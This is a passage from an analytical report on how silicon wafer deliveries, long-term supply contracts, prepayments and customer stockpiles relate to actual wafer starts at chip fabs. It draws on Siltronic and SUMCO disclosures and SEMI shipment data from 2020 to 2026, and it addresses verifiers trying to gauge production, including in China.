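| Dollars per euro | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Revenue per square inch | $1.10 | $0.88 | $0.75 |
| Share of area in 300mm wafers | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Share going to fabs in South Korea | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Adjustment for date of sale | −2% | none | +2% |
| **300mm wafers in 2025** | **2.1 million** | **3.4 million** | **4.9 million** |
| **Per month** | **174,000** | **286,000** | **411,000** |

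The high estimate is 2.4 times the low one, but the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, combining them as a root sum of squares narrows the range to 2.6 million to 4.2 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the price. South Korean customers might pay more than average because they buy advanced wafers, or less because memory chips mostly use polished wafers rather than epitaxial ones.

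The change from year to year may be no more reliable than the level, because an error cancels out only if it stays the same in both years. Siltronic's sales to South Korea, for example, fell by 3% in euros but rose by 1% in dollars and, converted at the industry's average prices, by about 8% in area. The better estimate of the growth in area is 1% if Siltronic's prices there held steady under long-term agreements, or about 8% if they fell in line with the industry's average.

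The result also covers only one supplier. To estimate all deliveries to South Korea, an analyst would have to divide by Siltronic's share of the South Korean market, which the company doesn't publish. Siltronic had about 13% of world wafer revenue, but its share could easily be lower in South Korea, the home country of its competitor SK Siltron. A share of 18% would imply total deliveries of 19 million wafers a year, and a share of 8% would imply 43 million.

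The method fails earlier for mainland China, because Siltronic reports sales to mainland China and Taiwan as a single figure, €490.3 million. TSMC bought at least €175 million of wafers. If it used all of them in Taiwan, up to €315 million is left for mainland China and Siltronic's other customers in Taiwan. At the average price, mainland fabs could therefore have received anything from almost no wafers to about 3.7 million. Even an exact figure would cover only imports from one company, and Hashimoto believed that China's memory makers mostly use wafers made in China.

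## How do long-term contracts separate deliveries from use?

Many chipmakers buy wafers under long-term agreements (LTAs), multi-year contracts that fix the volume and price in advance. The volume reflects the demand the chipmaker expected when it signed, perhaps several years ago, but its wafer starts depend on how many chips it can sell now. Even an accurate estimate of a wafer maker's deliveries therefore doesn't show whether its customers needed the wafers.

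### Why wafer makers wanted contracts before building

Siltronic's capital spending in 2022 and 2023 was €2.39 billion, or 72% of its sales in those years, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It was building a 300mm plant in Singapore. By the time many customers had approved the plant's wafers, in 2025, demand was lower than Siltronic had expected, so it slowed the expansion. It still had to start depreciating the plant, and the group's depreciation and amortisation rose from €238.5 million in 2024 to €343.3 million in 2025.

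SUMCO had the same problem. Its chairman, Hashimoto, estimated in August 2025 that depreciation would reach roughly ¥100 billion that year, up from less than ¥40 billion in 2019. SUMCO starts depreciating a new facility even if it isn't operating yet.

A wafer maker that builds capacity based on its own forecast bears all of this cost if the forecast is wrong. An LTA passes part of the risk to the customer, and a prepayment also provides cash for construction. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that GlobalWafers usually asked for 20% to 30% of an order's value in advance. By the end of June 2021, the company had received about NT$19 billion (roughly $680 million) in prepayments, and by August its orders under LTAs exceeded NT$100 billion.

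Chipmakers had their own reasons to sign. They told SUMCO that the industry would be short of around 800,000 wafers a month even if wafer makers went ahead with all their investments. If they meant 300mm wafers, that is about 8% of average monthly shipments in 2025. They also argued that wafers made up only 3% of their costs, while a shortage could stop all their plants.

Blank wafers make up about 3% of the cost of running a fab, which helps to explain why a chipmaker might accept wafers it can't use. Buying a third more than it needs would add about 1% to its costs, far less than it would lose by stopping production for a month. The 3% figure also suggests that a government preparing to break an agreement could stockpile a year's supply of wafers for about 3% of its fabs' annual running costs.

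### What the contracts fix

The contracts are private, so outsiders mostly learn about the terms from what companies tell investors.

The central term in a long-term contract is the volume, which can be set month by month or as a total for a year or the whole term. A total gives the customer more freedom to reschedule deliveries. At the end of 2025, Siltronic expected more than €4.6 billion of revenue from contracts it had already signed. It expected about a fifth of that, roughly €920 million, in 2026, so customers had committed before the year began to purchases equal to about 68% of Siltronic's 2025 sales.

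The price is usually fixed too. Hashimoto said most of SUMCO's LTAs had a single fixed price, while some for the most advanced wafers had prices that rose in steps. If spot prices fall below the contract price, a customer with enough stock has a reason to delay deliveries and buy any extra wafers elsewhere. If spot prices rise above it, the same customer has a reason to take every wafer the contract allows and store the surplus. Deliveries can therefore change with the spot price even if wafer starts don't.

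*Take-or-pay* clauses charge the customer even for wafers it refuses. Some contracts let the customer collect those wafers later without paying again, while under others it loses them. In their remarks to investors, the companies rarely say which terms apply.

A contract may allow the customer to postpone deliveries, or the customer and supplier may agree to a delay later. They can add the postponed wafers to the following months' deliveries, or extend the contract and deliver them at the end.

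If a customer refuses to take or pay for wafers, the supplier may be able to keep the prepayment, charge for the shortfall or sue. Siltronic can also stop deliveries to customers that pay late. But a wafer maker has good reason to be lenient, because it relies on a few large customers. Siltronic's 20 largest account for about 91% of its sales. Siltronic's customers have no right to return delivered wafers that meet the terms of the contract, so a fab that accepts too many must store them, sell them or find another use for them.

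### A fab that needs only three-quarters of its wafers

Suppose a fab has agreed to buy 100,000 wafers a month for three years. Demand for its chips weakens, and in the first year it starts only 75,000 a month. It has committed to buying 1.2 million wafers that year but uses 900,000. For simplicity, assume no wafers go to other uses.

If the fab takes all 1.2 million contracted wafers, deliveries exceed its 900,000 starts by a third, and its stock grows by 300,000 wafers, enough for four months at the current rate. If it postpones delivery of the surplus, deliveries match starts. If it pays for the full volume but leaves the surplus with the supplier, deliveries still match starts, but an analyst who converted the supplier's revenue into wafers would get 1.2 million, overstating both.

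Suppose starts recover to 100,000 a month in the second year. The table shows how deliveries would then compare with starts. Revenue is given as the number of wafers it would pay for at the contract price.

| What the fab does | Year 1 starts | Year 1 deliveries | Year 1 revenue, in wafers | Year 2 starts | Year 2 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes everything, then uses up the surplus | 0.9 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 0.9 million |
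| Postpones the surplus to year 2 | 0.9 million | 0.9 million | 0.9 million | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Postpones the surplus to the end of the contract | 0.9 million | 0.9 million | 0.9 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Pays without taking, and loses the wafers | 0.9 million | 0.9 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |

In the first row, deliveries fall by 25% in the second year while wafer starts rise by 33%, and deliveries understate that year's starts by a quarter. Over the two years, deliveries and starts both total 2.1 million wafers.

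But the fab can use up its surplus only if the supplier agrees to deliver less or if starts rise above the contracted volume. If neither happens, 100,000 wafers arrive each month, 100,000 enter the production line, and the extra 300,000 stay in the storeroom until the contract ends. Something like this may have been happening in August 2025, when Hashimoto said customers were starting more wafers but their stocks were not falling at all.

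The second and third rows differ only in when the postponed wafers arrive. If they arrive in the second year on top of the normal volume, deliveries exceed starts by 25% and the fab ends up with the stock it had tried to avoid. If they arrive after the contract's original end date, they replace wafers the fab would have ordered anyway, so deliveries do not ever have to exceed starts.

### How the contracts held up

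SUMCO's customers appear to have taken the wafers at first and postponed deliveries later. Hashimoto said in August 2025 that customers had bought wafers in line with their contracts, "at least initially", and that their wafer inventories had surged as a result. None had blatantly ignored its commitments. They were still paying the agreed prices, and the average price across SUMCO's long-term agreements was rising slightly.

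The delivery dates were less firm. Hashimoto said SUMCO could not force customers to take wafers they didn't need, and that postponements by customers with LTAs had become "excessive". The normal solution was to extend the contract, and SUMCO had done this with its existing contracts, so they would not begin to expire until around 2027.

An extension can lower the monthly volume without changing the total. The fab in the example agreed to buy 3.6 million wafers over three years, or 100,000 a month. If the supplier agrees to spread the same wafers over four years, the rate falls to 75,000 a month. An outsider who knew about the original contract but not the extension would overestimate monthly deliveries by a third.

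This account comes from the seller, which has a reason to assure investors that its contracts are sound. But Hashimoto also admitted that LTAs had contributed to high customer stocks and might be delaying the wafer market's recovery, and that under an LTA sales trends were "not real-time". He didn't describe any customer paying for wafers and leaving them with SUMCO. In SUMCO's case, at least, overcommitment seems usually to have led to surplus stock and postponement.

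Sales outside LTAs may be a better guide to what fabs need at the time, because customers without a commitment can order less, although they can still stockpile. SUMCO itself made almost no spot sales of 300mm wafers. Most of the group's spot business was at its subsidiary FST, which had a policy of not signing LTAs. An outsider who could separate the two kinds of sale would learn more from a change in FST's volumes than from an equal change in SUMCO's.

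In early 2026, SUMCO still expected customers to honor the prices in their long-term agreements, even though spot prices for 200mm wafers were falling, according to a transcript published by Stock Alarm.

### What happens to a prepayment

Some wafer makers publish the total prepayments they hold, and an analyst might hope to use this balance to follow deliveries. When a customer pays in advance, the wafer maker records the payment as a liability because it owes the customer wafers. As it delivers them, it turns part of the liability into revenue. Wacker, a German chemicals group that makes polysilicon, the raw material for wafers, turns a fixed portion of the advance payment into revenue with each delivery.

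Suppose the fab in the example pays $100 a wafer, close to the 2025 industry average. The three-year contract is then worth $360 million. The fab prepays 25%, or $90 million, so each wafer delivered uses up $25 of the prepayment. The fab pays the other $75 on delivery, and the wafer maker records $100 of revenue.

If the fab takes everything in the first year and uses up the surplus in the second, the supplier's accounts show:

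| | Starts | Deliveries | Cash from customer | Revenue | Prepayment left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | – | – | $90 million | none | $90 million |
| Year 1 | 0.9 million | 1.2 million | $90 million | $120 million | $60 million |
| Year 2 | 1.2 million | 0.9 million | $67.5 million | $90 million | $37.5 million |

The prepayment falls by $30 million in the year the fab runs at three-quarters of its planned rate, but by only $22.5 million when it runs at the full rate. At best, the balance follows deliveries, so estimating wafer starts from it leads to the same errors as estimating them from deliveries.

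The supplier's prepayment liability can also fall when it delivers nothing. A refund reduces the liability without creating revenue. If a customer gives up its right to wafers it has paid for, the supplier can record the remaining prepayment as revenue without shipping them. The first payment under a new contract raises the liability long before the fab receives any wafers.

### Siltronic's prepayments

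Siltronic's prepayments fell by €49.9 million in 2025, from €565.9 million to €516.0 million. Its accounts contain enough detail to explain most of the change.

| Customer prepayments | € million |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 565.9 |
| Turned into sales during 2025 | −45.5 |
| New payments less any refunds (implied) | +19.6 |
| Currency and other non-cash changes (implied) | −24.0 |
| End of 2025 | 516.0 |

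Siltronic publishes the two balances and the €45.5 million it turned into sales. The other two figures follow from its cash flow statement, which shows that prepayments reduced operating cash flow by €25.9 million. New payments must therefore have offset €19.6 million of the amount turned into sales. The remaining €24.0 million of the fall in the balance involved no cash. Exchange rates are the most likely cause, because the US dollar fell by 11% against the euro between the two dates and the Singapore dollar by 6%. Nearly half of the fall in the balance was therefore probably unrelated to wafers.

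Even the €45.5 million that did come from deliveries is a poor measure of their size, because it was only 3.4% of Siltronic's sales for the year. Customers paid for the rest in the ordinary way, which didn't affect the balance.

The due dates are more informative and suggest that customers postponed deliveries. At the end of 2024, Siltronic classed €57.3 million of prepayments as current, expecting to settle them within a year. It turned only €45.5 million into sales in that time, about a fifth less. The weaker dollar could explain less than half of the gap, and later deliveries could explain the rest.

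Siltronic also increased the portion of the prepayment balance due after more than five years from €89.9 million to €376.5 million, or from 16% of the total to 73%. Extended contracts would have this effect, although Siltronic doesn't give a reason. It classed only €9.5 million as due in 2026, about 1% of the contracted revenue it expected that year. Deliveries under LTAs could therefore be large while the prepayment balance hardly changed.

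Siltronic expected to earn all of its €4.6 billion of contracted revenue by 2030, yet some of its customer prepayments are due after more than five years, and so after 2030. Some of these may relate to later wafers that Siltronic doesn't yet count as contracted revenue, or customers may get the benefit of their prepayments only when their contracts end. In either case, an analyst can't assume, as in the example, that each wafer uses up a fixed share of the prepayment.

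Siltronic's quarterly figure for customer prepayments covers only the long-term portion, which fell by €24.0 million in the first quarter of 2026, from €506.5 million to €482.5 million. Comparing the March figure with the December total of €516.0 million, which includes the short-term portion, would overstate the fall as €33.5 million. Some of the €24.0 million may also have been money moving into the short-term portion as its due date came within a year.

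### One-year orders in China

In October 2026, Xi'an Eswin, a Chinese maker of 300mm wafers, described orders that fix price and volume for only one year. This shorter term limits how long a bad forecast can affect deliveries. If the fab in the example took its full volume and kept starting 75,000 wafers a month, it would have 300,000 surplus wafers after a year and 900,000 by the end of a three-year LTA. With annual orders, it could buy less in the second year and start using up the surplus.

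Within the year, though, an annual order separates deliveries from starts just as an LTA does. Deliveries may also change abruptly at each renewal, because a fab that had too many wafers in December could cut its order sharply in January without changing its production. Anyone using deliveries to follow such a fab would need to know its renewal dates.

Annual orders are also harder to see in company accounts. Siltronic excludes contracts with an original term of a year or less from its contracted revenue figure, as accounting rules allow. A wafer maker that sold only on annual orders and reported the same way would show no contracted revenue, even if it had sold its whole output for the coming year. Other Chinese wafer makers may sell on different terms from Eswin's.

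### New contracts in 2026

Customers regained interest in long commitments as demand for AI chips grew. In July 2026, GlobalWafers (2026) announced plans for a ten-year LTA with the memory chip maker Micron. Micron would provide $500 million of "strategic financing support" for GlobalWafers' operations in the United States. In *Micron's 10-year deal with GlobalWafers signals tighter 12-inch supply*, Chen (2026) called it the longest and potentially the largest LTA in the company's history.

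The deal was not yet final. GlobalWafers' announcement and Focus Taiwan's *GlobalWafers, Micron reach consensus on long-term partnership deal* (2026) both described a "mutual intent", with the details left to later agreements. It is also unclear whether the $500 million is a prepayment. If it is, and it covers GlobalWafers' usual 20% to 30% of the order's value, the order would be worth between $1.7 billion and $2.5 billion. If it is a loan, GlobalWafers will repay it in cash, and the amount doesn't indicate how many wafers Micron will buy.

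Chen's *GlobalWafers says AI demand is lifting utilization* (2026) reported that GlobalWafers was in talks on a new round of long-term agreements (LTAs) in August and expected tighter supply to push up spot prices. Quartr's *GlobalWafers (6488) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reported that the company's LTAs were expanding and that customers' inventories were returning to normal.

By November GlobalWafers was using all its existing capacity, and demand exceeded supply for some products, according to Quartr's *GlobalWafers Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). It was negotiating prices case by case and expected long-term agreements to help raise its average price from 2027. Its investment in 2027 and 2028 would depend partly on customer commitments, much as new plants had in 2021. As of August, SUMCO didn't plan to restart work on entirely new plants unless wafer prices rose significantly, according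 to Quartr's *Sumco Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

In 2025, chipmakers with too many wafers wanted to postpone deliveries. Now that supply is tight and spot prices are likely to rise, they have reason to take their full contracted volume even if they can't use all of it yet. SUMCO reported in August that some customers were already adding to their stocks because they were worried about supply.

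Supply problems can also make deliveries fall short of starts. In July a fire at GlobalWafers' plant in Novara, Italy, damaged part of a 200mm production line and disrupted shipments. Customers with enough blank wafers in stock could have kept production at its normal level, whatever volume their contracts had promised.

A ten-year contract signed in 2026 would commit Micron to volumes into the mid-2030s, based on a forecast made while demand for memory was booming. Hashimoto told analysts in 2025 that he didn't want SUMCO's next round of contracts to lock it into overly long terms or overly large volumes again, but that customers could be very persistent.

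## How far did deliveries drift from wafer starts between 2022 and 2026?

From 2022 to 2026, the wafer industry went from shortage to glut and back towards shortage. SEMI's quarterly shipment total was 3,741 million square inches (MSI) in the third quarter of 2022, 2,834 in the first quarter of 2024 and 3,756 in the third quarter of 2026. Chipmakers bought more wafers than they started for much of this period and drew on their stocks for some of it, so starts must have moved differently from deliveries. Outsiders have to estimate the gap from wafer makers' comments about their customers and a few figures from fabs.

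### Deliveries from one peak to the next

The table gives the quarterly totals in MSI from SEMI, with the second and third quarters of 2026 from Evertiq.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,920 | 3,152 | 3,135 | 3,200 | 12,407 |
| 2021 | 3,337 | 3,534 | 3,649 | 3,645 | 14,165 |
| 2022 | 3,679 | 3,704 | 3,741 | 3,589 | 14,713 |
| 2023 | 3,265 | 3,331 | 3,010 | 2,996 | 12,602 |
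| 2024 | 2,834 | 3,035 | 3,214 | 3,182 | 12,265 |
| 2025 | 2,896 | 3,327 | 3,313 | 3,437 | 12,973 |
| 2026 | 3,275 | 3,573 | 3,756 | – | – |

Deliveries fell by 24% in the six quarters after the 2022 peak and took another ten to pass it, by 0.4%.

Deliveries of 300mm wafers held up much better than those of 200mm wafers. Mayuki Hashimoto, then SUMCO's chairman, said in February 2026 that 300mm deliveries had fallen 11% in 2023, then risen 2% in 2024 and 9% in 2025, according to the transcript published by Stock Alarm. He said 200mm deliveries had fallen 21%, 13% and 4% in those years. Compounding these rates puts 300mm deliveries in 2025 within about 1% of their 2022 level and 200mm deliveries a third below theirs.

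SUMCO's growth rates are consistent with SEMI's totals. Assuming all smaller wafers followed the 200mm trend, the two sources agree if 300mm wafers made up about 67% of the area in 2022, 69% in 2023 and 75% in 2024. SUMCO's *Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) provides a rough check on these shares. In it, an analyst put the 300mm market at 6.4 million wafers a month in the first quarter of 2024 and 7.6 million in the third and fourth. The first figure equals 74% of SEMI's area for that quarter.

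### SUMCO's chart of customer inventory

SUMCO regularly shows investors a chart that covers most of the material balance for 300mm wafers. The version in its results slides, *2019年12月期 決算説明会* (2020), plots how many wafers customers put into production, bought and held, and how many months of inventory they had. The data are quarterly from 2014 and monthly from mid-2018. Later versions also separate logic from memory.

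Outsiders can't read wafer quantities directly from the chart because both axes are labelled only as indices. Hashimoto confirmed in February 2026 that SUMCO does not show the number of months. The 2020 slides give 300mm shipments in thousands of wafers a month, which an outsider could try to use to recover the scale. If the purchases bar represented 7.6 million wafers a month, an inputs bar 95% as tall would represent 7.2 million.

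That works only if the axis starts at zero and both charts measure the same purchases, which is doubtful. In Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst pointed out that one SUMCO chart showed flat wafer shipments between the second and third quarters while the other showed customers' purchases rising. Hashimoto replied that this was difficult to explain, then discussed customers' contracts.

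SUMCO marks the chart as its own estimate, and the slides do not explain the method. The company knows exactly what it delivered, but it has only around 20% of the world market, according to Morningstar's SUMCO page, *3436*, so it has to infer most of its customers' purchases. It also has to infer all of their wafer starts. Some of the information it uses probably comes from the customers. Hashimoto said that dealing with their senior managers gave him very good market intelligence.

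SUMCO also has an interest in the result. It can tell investors that weak sales reflect high customer stocks rather than lost market share, and that falling stocks will bring a recovery. But the chart has often been bad news for the company, and Hashimoto's forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In May 2024 he thought wafer volumes could grow by 17% to 18% in 2025 if stocks returned to normal, but 300mm deliveries grew by 9%. In February 2026 he expected 300mm volumes to be flat or slightly higher, with a "very dramatic correction" in purchases for older logic chips. Total deliveries in the first three quarters of 2026 were 11% higher than a year earlier. The record suggests that customer stocks are hard to predict, even for a company that studies them closely, more than it suggests a consistent bias.

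In SUMCO's *Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), an analyst asked Hashimoto whether customers were moving from their old wafer inventory levels of two weeks or one month to around two months. Hashimoto thought they were aiming for about two months, but said some held three or more and some apparently close to six. An industry average would hide most of that variation.

### Falling use and rising stocks in 2023

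The fall in deliveries in 2023 seems to have come mainly from lower use, especially in memory.

Hashimoto described the memory and logic markets separately in SUMCO's *Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). Every memory maker had cut production significantly. Their use of polished wafers was dropping sharply, which he called rare, while their stocks were still rising steeply. In logic, stocks of epitaxial wafers were at a record high too, but use was declining only gradually and some companies had barely cut output.

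He attributed the difference to how the two industries work. Most logic chips come from foundries, which manufacture to order, whereas memory makers produce in anticipation of demand and tend to overshoot. By late 2023 they had large stocks of unsold chips and blank wafers. Even after chip sales recovered, they could sell the stored chips before starting more wafers and use the stored blanks before buying more, so wafer makers would be the last to see the recovery.

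If customers' wafer stocks were growing during 2023, fabs started fewer wafers than they received, so production fell further than SEMI's reported shipments did.

Hashimoto estimated that customers bought around 10 million more wafers than they should have between 2020 and 2022. He appears to have meant 300mm wafers, in which case the excess was about six weeks' supply at the 2023 rate of roughly 7 million a month. He compared purchases with a long-term trend based on world GDP rather than counting wafers in warehouses, so his estimate depends on whether that trend was the right one.

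Lower use, rather than the end of overbuying, must explain at least 60% of the fall in deliveries. Suppose customers had bought all 10 million excess wafers in 2022, the extreme case. That would be 274 MSI a quarter, so buying only what they needed would have cut quarterly deliveries from 3,741 MSI to about 3,467. Deliveries actually averaged 3,003 MSI a quarter in the second half of 2023, and customers' stocks had not yet come down much.

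Purchases can also drop because orders are delayed. Memory makers bought fewer wafers in both March and September 2023. Hashimoto told an analyst that the March drop had only delayed orders by a month, since purchases recovered in April, but that in September some customers stopped ordering and had no plans to catch up. SEMI's totals fit this account, as shipments rose by 2% in the second quarter of 2023 and then fell by nearly 10% in the third.

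By May 2024, starts had come to exceed deliveries, at least among SUMCO's customers, who were "producing from wafer inventory". The 300mm market had shrunk by 5% in the first quarter even though demand for chips had stopped falling. Deliveries reached their low of 2,834 MSI in early 2024, but starts probably reached theirs in 2023. Using SEMI's series to date the recovery in production would therefore put it too late.

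### More starts without more purchases

Customer inventory fell during 2024 but was rising again by February 2025, in both logic and memory. In August 2025 Hashimoto told analysts that wafer inputs were rising solidly, but customers already had so many wafers that they were not buying more (SUMCO's August 2025 transcript). He also said their inventory was not falling at all.

These statements are consistent if customers had previously been buying more wafers than they used, because they could then use more without buying more or reducing their stock. Suppose a fab buys 100,000 wafers a month and starts 90,000, so its stock grows by 10,000 a month. If it raises starts to 100,000 and leaves purchases unchanged, its stock stops growing but doesn't shrink. Production rises by 11% while deliveries stay the same.

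In February 2026, chipmakers were still buying more wafers for logic than they put into production. The surplus was in wafers for older chips. In August 2025 Hashimoto said wafers for logic at 7 nanometres and finer were "on fire", while the stock situation at 28 and 40 nanometres showed no sign of recovery. Chipmakers name generations of manufacturing technology after these measurements, and smaller numbers are more advanced. A year earlier, SUMCO had reported that customers held almost no inventory of the 300mm wafers used mainly for generative AI.

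A fab with wafers for 28-nanometre chips in its storeroom can't simply use them for AI processors, because the most advanced chips need wafers that are harder to make. The long-term agreements made the imbalance worse, since they fixed a total volume without dividing it between older and advanced types. According to Hashimoto, some customers rented warehouses for wafers they did not need, and those warehouses were full by November 2025.

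Deliveries therefore probably tracked starts closely for the most advanced logic chips but not for older logic. A fab with almost no stock can't start many more wafers than it receives, and one short of wafers has little reason to let them accumulate. But advanced wafers were too small a share of the total for SEMI's series to track starts closely. Hashimoto put leading-edge demand, including high-bandwidth memory, at 600,000 to 700,000 wafers a month in November 2025. That is less than a tenth of the 7.6 million a month that the whole 300mm market had reached in late 2024.

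### The jump in the second quarter of 2025

Shipments rose 15%, from 2,896 MSI in the first quarter of 2025 to 3,327 in the second, the largest increase between consecutive quarters in the table. According to an analyst at SUMCO's August briefing, the company's own estimate of the increase for 300mm wafers was about 18%. Hashimoto nevertheless thought that real 300mm demand had been about the same in both quarters. He believed that some chipmakers and wafer makers with financial years ending in March had held back orders and sales until April.

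If the same was true for all wafer sizes, real demand was about 3,112 MSI in each quarter. SEMI's figures would then have been 7% too low for the first quarter and 7% too high for the second. Moving 216 MSI, about six days' deliveries, from the first quarter to the second would turn two equal quarters into a 15% jump.

Some evidence supports Hashimoto. Shipments rose from the first quarter to the second in every year from 2020 to 2026, by an average of about 5% excluding 2025, so there seems to be a seasonal pattern. SUMCO said it did not adjust its shipments in this way, and its sales were much smoother. The analyst calculated that SUMCO's volume across all sizes rose by only about 4% in the second quarter, and Hashimoto said the company's market share had not really changed.

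The third-quarter figures are harder to reconcile with his view. If customers had only postponed purchases from March to April, deliveries should have fallen back to around 3,100 MSI. They were 3,313 MSI, almost the same as in the second quarter, and SUMCO's chart of 300mm shipments was also flat. Either demand rose in the third quarter, which Hashimoto had not expected, or much of the second-quarter increase was not due to postponed purchases, or both.

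Hashimoto probably quoted growth figures for all wafer sizes by mistake when he described 300mm shipments to analysts. He said the area of 300mm wafers shipped worldwide had grown by around 2% in the first quarter compared with a year earlier, 9% in the second and 6% over the half-year. Those figures are close to the growth in SEMI's total for all sizes, which was 2.2%, 9.6% and 6.0%. SEMI's group of wafer makers had reported 6% growth for 300mm wafers in the first quarter. If he did quote the wrong figures, 300mm shipments grew faster than he said.

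A verifier monitoring production who saw a 15% rise in deliveries might suspect that fabs were increasing production, when some had only timed their deliveries for accounting reasons. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter of the previous year removes a regular seasonal effect, but not one that is unusually large in a single year.

### Building stocks again in 2026

In early 2026 most people in the industry still expected customers to reduce their stocks. In May, Keating's *Sumco Soars But Their Downturn Recovery Still Remains Very Much A Work* (2026) reported that inventories were still mostly at record levels, though they were levelling off in memory and improving rapidly for wafers used in high-end DRAM, the main type of working memory. Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) also reported that month that continuing inventory adjustments were keeping demand for 200mm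 and smaller wafers weak.

Deliveries then rose 9.1% in the second quarter and 5.1% in the third. SEMI (2026) credited the second-quarter growth to AI-related demand and a recovery in industrial and automotive chips. Some customers were also adding to their stocks because they feared a shortage, although Quartr reported that inventory adjustments were continuing. By November, wafer makers saw supply beginning to tighten, according to Morningstar analyst Phelix Lee.

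Stockbuilding could explain all of the growth in deliveries after the first quarter of 2026. Deliveries were 3,275 MSI in that quarter and exceeded that level by a total of 779 MSI over the next two. If starts had stayed at 3,275 MSI a quarter and all of the extra wafers had gone into storage, customers' stocks would have grown by about three weeks' use. Chipmakers worried about a shortage could easily have added that much.

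They probably did not store all of it. Demand for AI chips was strong, and SEMI reported that chipmakers were investing heavily in new capacity. Customers with large stocks of older types may also have been using them up while others bought extra wafers, in which case starts could have risen even faster than deliveries. SEMI's figures alone therefore fit anything from no growth in starts to growth of more than 15% in six months.

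When customers fear a wafer shortage, they order more than they need, so deliveries overstate production. The extra orders make wafers scarcer, which gives other customers a reason to do the same. The overbuying from 2020 to 2022 that Hashimoto described seems to have worked like this, and it ended with two years of weak sales. If customers in 2026 are repeating it, deliveries will eventually fall again without an equivalent fall in production.

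### Comparisons with figures from fabs

Figures from chipmakers avoid the problem of interpreting a supplier's estimates, but they are hard to match with SEMI's total.

The IC Insights figures cited at the beginning allow the most direct comparison, though they cover earlier years. Starts rose by 19.0% in 2021, while deliveries in SEMI's series rose by 14.2%. If stocks had been steady in 2020 and both sources covered the same fabs, customers must have used about half a month's supply from stock in 2021 to make up the difference. In 2019, starts fell by 4.7% while deliveries fell by 6.9% on SEMI's narrower definition, so customers would again have been drawing on stock.

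A half-month fall in stocks during the 2021 shortage is plausible, and would help to explain why chipmakers then wanted so many wafers. But the result comes from subtracting one large estimate from another. If IC Insights had overestimated the growth in starts by four percentage points, the fall in stocks would almost disappear.

In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC's shipments of finished wafers and SEMI's total were each about 8% above their average for the previous three quarters. The two don't match closely after allowing for the time wafers spend in production.

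Deliveries grew roughly 6% over the corresponding period, shifted back by about a quarter and a half to allow for this. The two-point difference is too small to attribute to stocks. TSMC's output is also only a small part of the industry's, and the company had unusually strong demand for its advanced chips, so a glut in older ones would barely show in its figures.

UMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, which mainly make older kinds of logic chip, are closer to the source of that glut. Both report wafer shipments and *utilisation*, the share of their capacity in use. Multiplying utilisation by capacity gives an estimate of activity, but the estimate lags if the company calculates utilisation from finished wafers. SMIC's figures are also harder to compare with SEMI's, because SMIC may buy wafers from Chinese suppliers that SEMI doesn't count.

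Hashimoto's remarks suggest that lines for older chips were underused even at TSMC. In February 2026 he told analysts that TSMC could not fill its Taiwanese capacity for 16- and 28-nanometre chips, so it made no sense to make the same chips at its plant in Kumamoto, Japan. TSMC had switched its plans for that plant to 3-nanometre production. This account was second-hand, as was his account of the memory makers' production cuts in 2023. Both fit the stock figures, but they come from the same supplier, so they are not independent confirmation.

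### Calculating the error from a change in stocks

The possible error follows directly from the material balance. Let *T* be the length of the period in months and *s* the average number of wafers started per month, so total starts are *sT*. Suppose that customers add *m* months' use to their stocks over the period, which is *ms* wafers. Leaving out other uses,

**deliveries = *sT* + *ms* = starts × (1 + *m* ÷ *T*)**

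An outsider who assumes that starts equal deliveries therefore overestimates starts by *m* ÷ *T*. If stocks fall, *m* is negative and the outsider underestimates starts by the same fraction.

| Change in stock | Error over a quarter | Over a year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month's use | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| One month's use | 33% | 8% | 3% |
| Two months' use | 67% | 17% | 6% |
| Five months' use | 167% | 42% | 14% |

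The third row might describe a fab that increased its stock from one month's supply to three. The last row is close to the extreme case Hashimoto mentioned in 2024, a customer whose stock had grown from one month's supply to nearly six. If that increase took two years, the customer's deliveries would have exceeded its average starts by about 21% over that period.

The errors were probably smaller for the whole industry. Hashimoto estimated an excess of 10 million wafers, or about 1.4 months' use. If customers bought that excess over the three years from 2020 to 2022, deliveries of 300mm wafers would have exceeded starts by an average of roughly 4%. If they bought all of it in 2022, deliveries would have exceeded starts by about 12% that year.

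The *m* in the formula is a number of wafers, expressed as months of average use, and can differ from the change in reported months of inventory. Suppose a fab holds 150,000 wafers and starts 100,000 a month, giving it 1.5 months of inventory. If its starts and purchases both fall to 75,000 a month, the same 150,000 wafers amount to two months of inventory. The reported figure rises by half a month even though deliveries have matched starts throughout. This could easily happen in a slump, so someone correcting SEMI's totals needs the actual stock as well as the number of months.

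A lasting change in how much inventory fabs hold makes deliveries differ from wafer starts only while stocks adjust, which might take a single quarter or several years. If fabs decide to hold two months' supply instead of one, they buy one extra month's wafers while they build the stock. After that, deliveries match starts again if production stays the same.

Stocks also limit errors in the other direction. A fab with two months' supply can start at most two months' worth of wafers beyond what it receives. With no deliveries, it could run normally for two months of a quarter before it had to stop. A fab that has built up six months' supply could run for the whole quarter and still have half its stock left.

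The formula implies that a verifier must know the change in stock to within 0.3 months' use, or about nine days, to estimate one quarter's starts to within 10%. SUMCO's chart can't provide this because it doesn't give quantities. Over a year, the same accuracy requires knowing the change to within 1.2 months' use, which a well-informed supplier's estimate might achieve.

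## Can wafer deliveries show how busy one country's fabs are?

A verifier would usually need to know about one country's fabs rather than the world's. China is a hard test case because its fabs buy blank wafers both from abroad and from a fast-growing domestic industry. SEMI expected China's fabs to have capacity for 3.21 million 300mm wafers a month in 2026, about a third of the world total, according to *关于2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026), a reply by the wafer maker National Silicon Industry Group (NSIG, 沪硅产业) to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange. That is a third more than the 2.4 million SEMI had forecast for 2026 in March 2023. But China doesn't publish how many wafers its fabs start.

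### The balance for a whole country

For a country, the material balance needs separate terms for trade:

**starts = imports + domestic deliveries − exports − growth in stocks − other uses**

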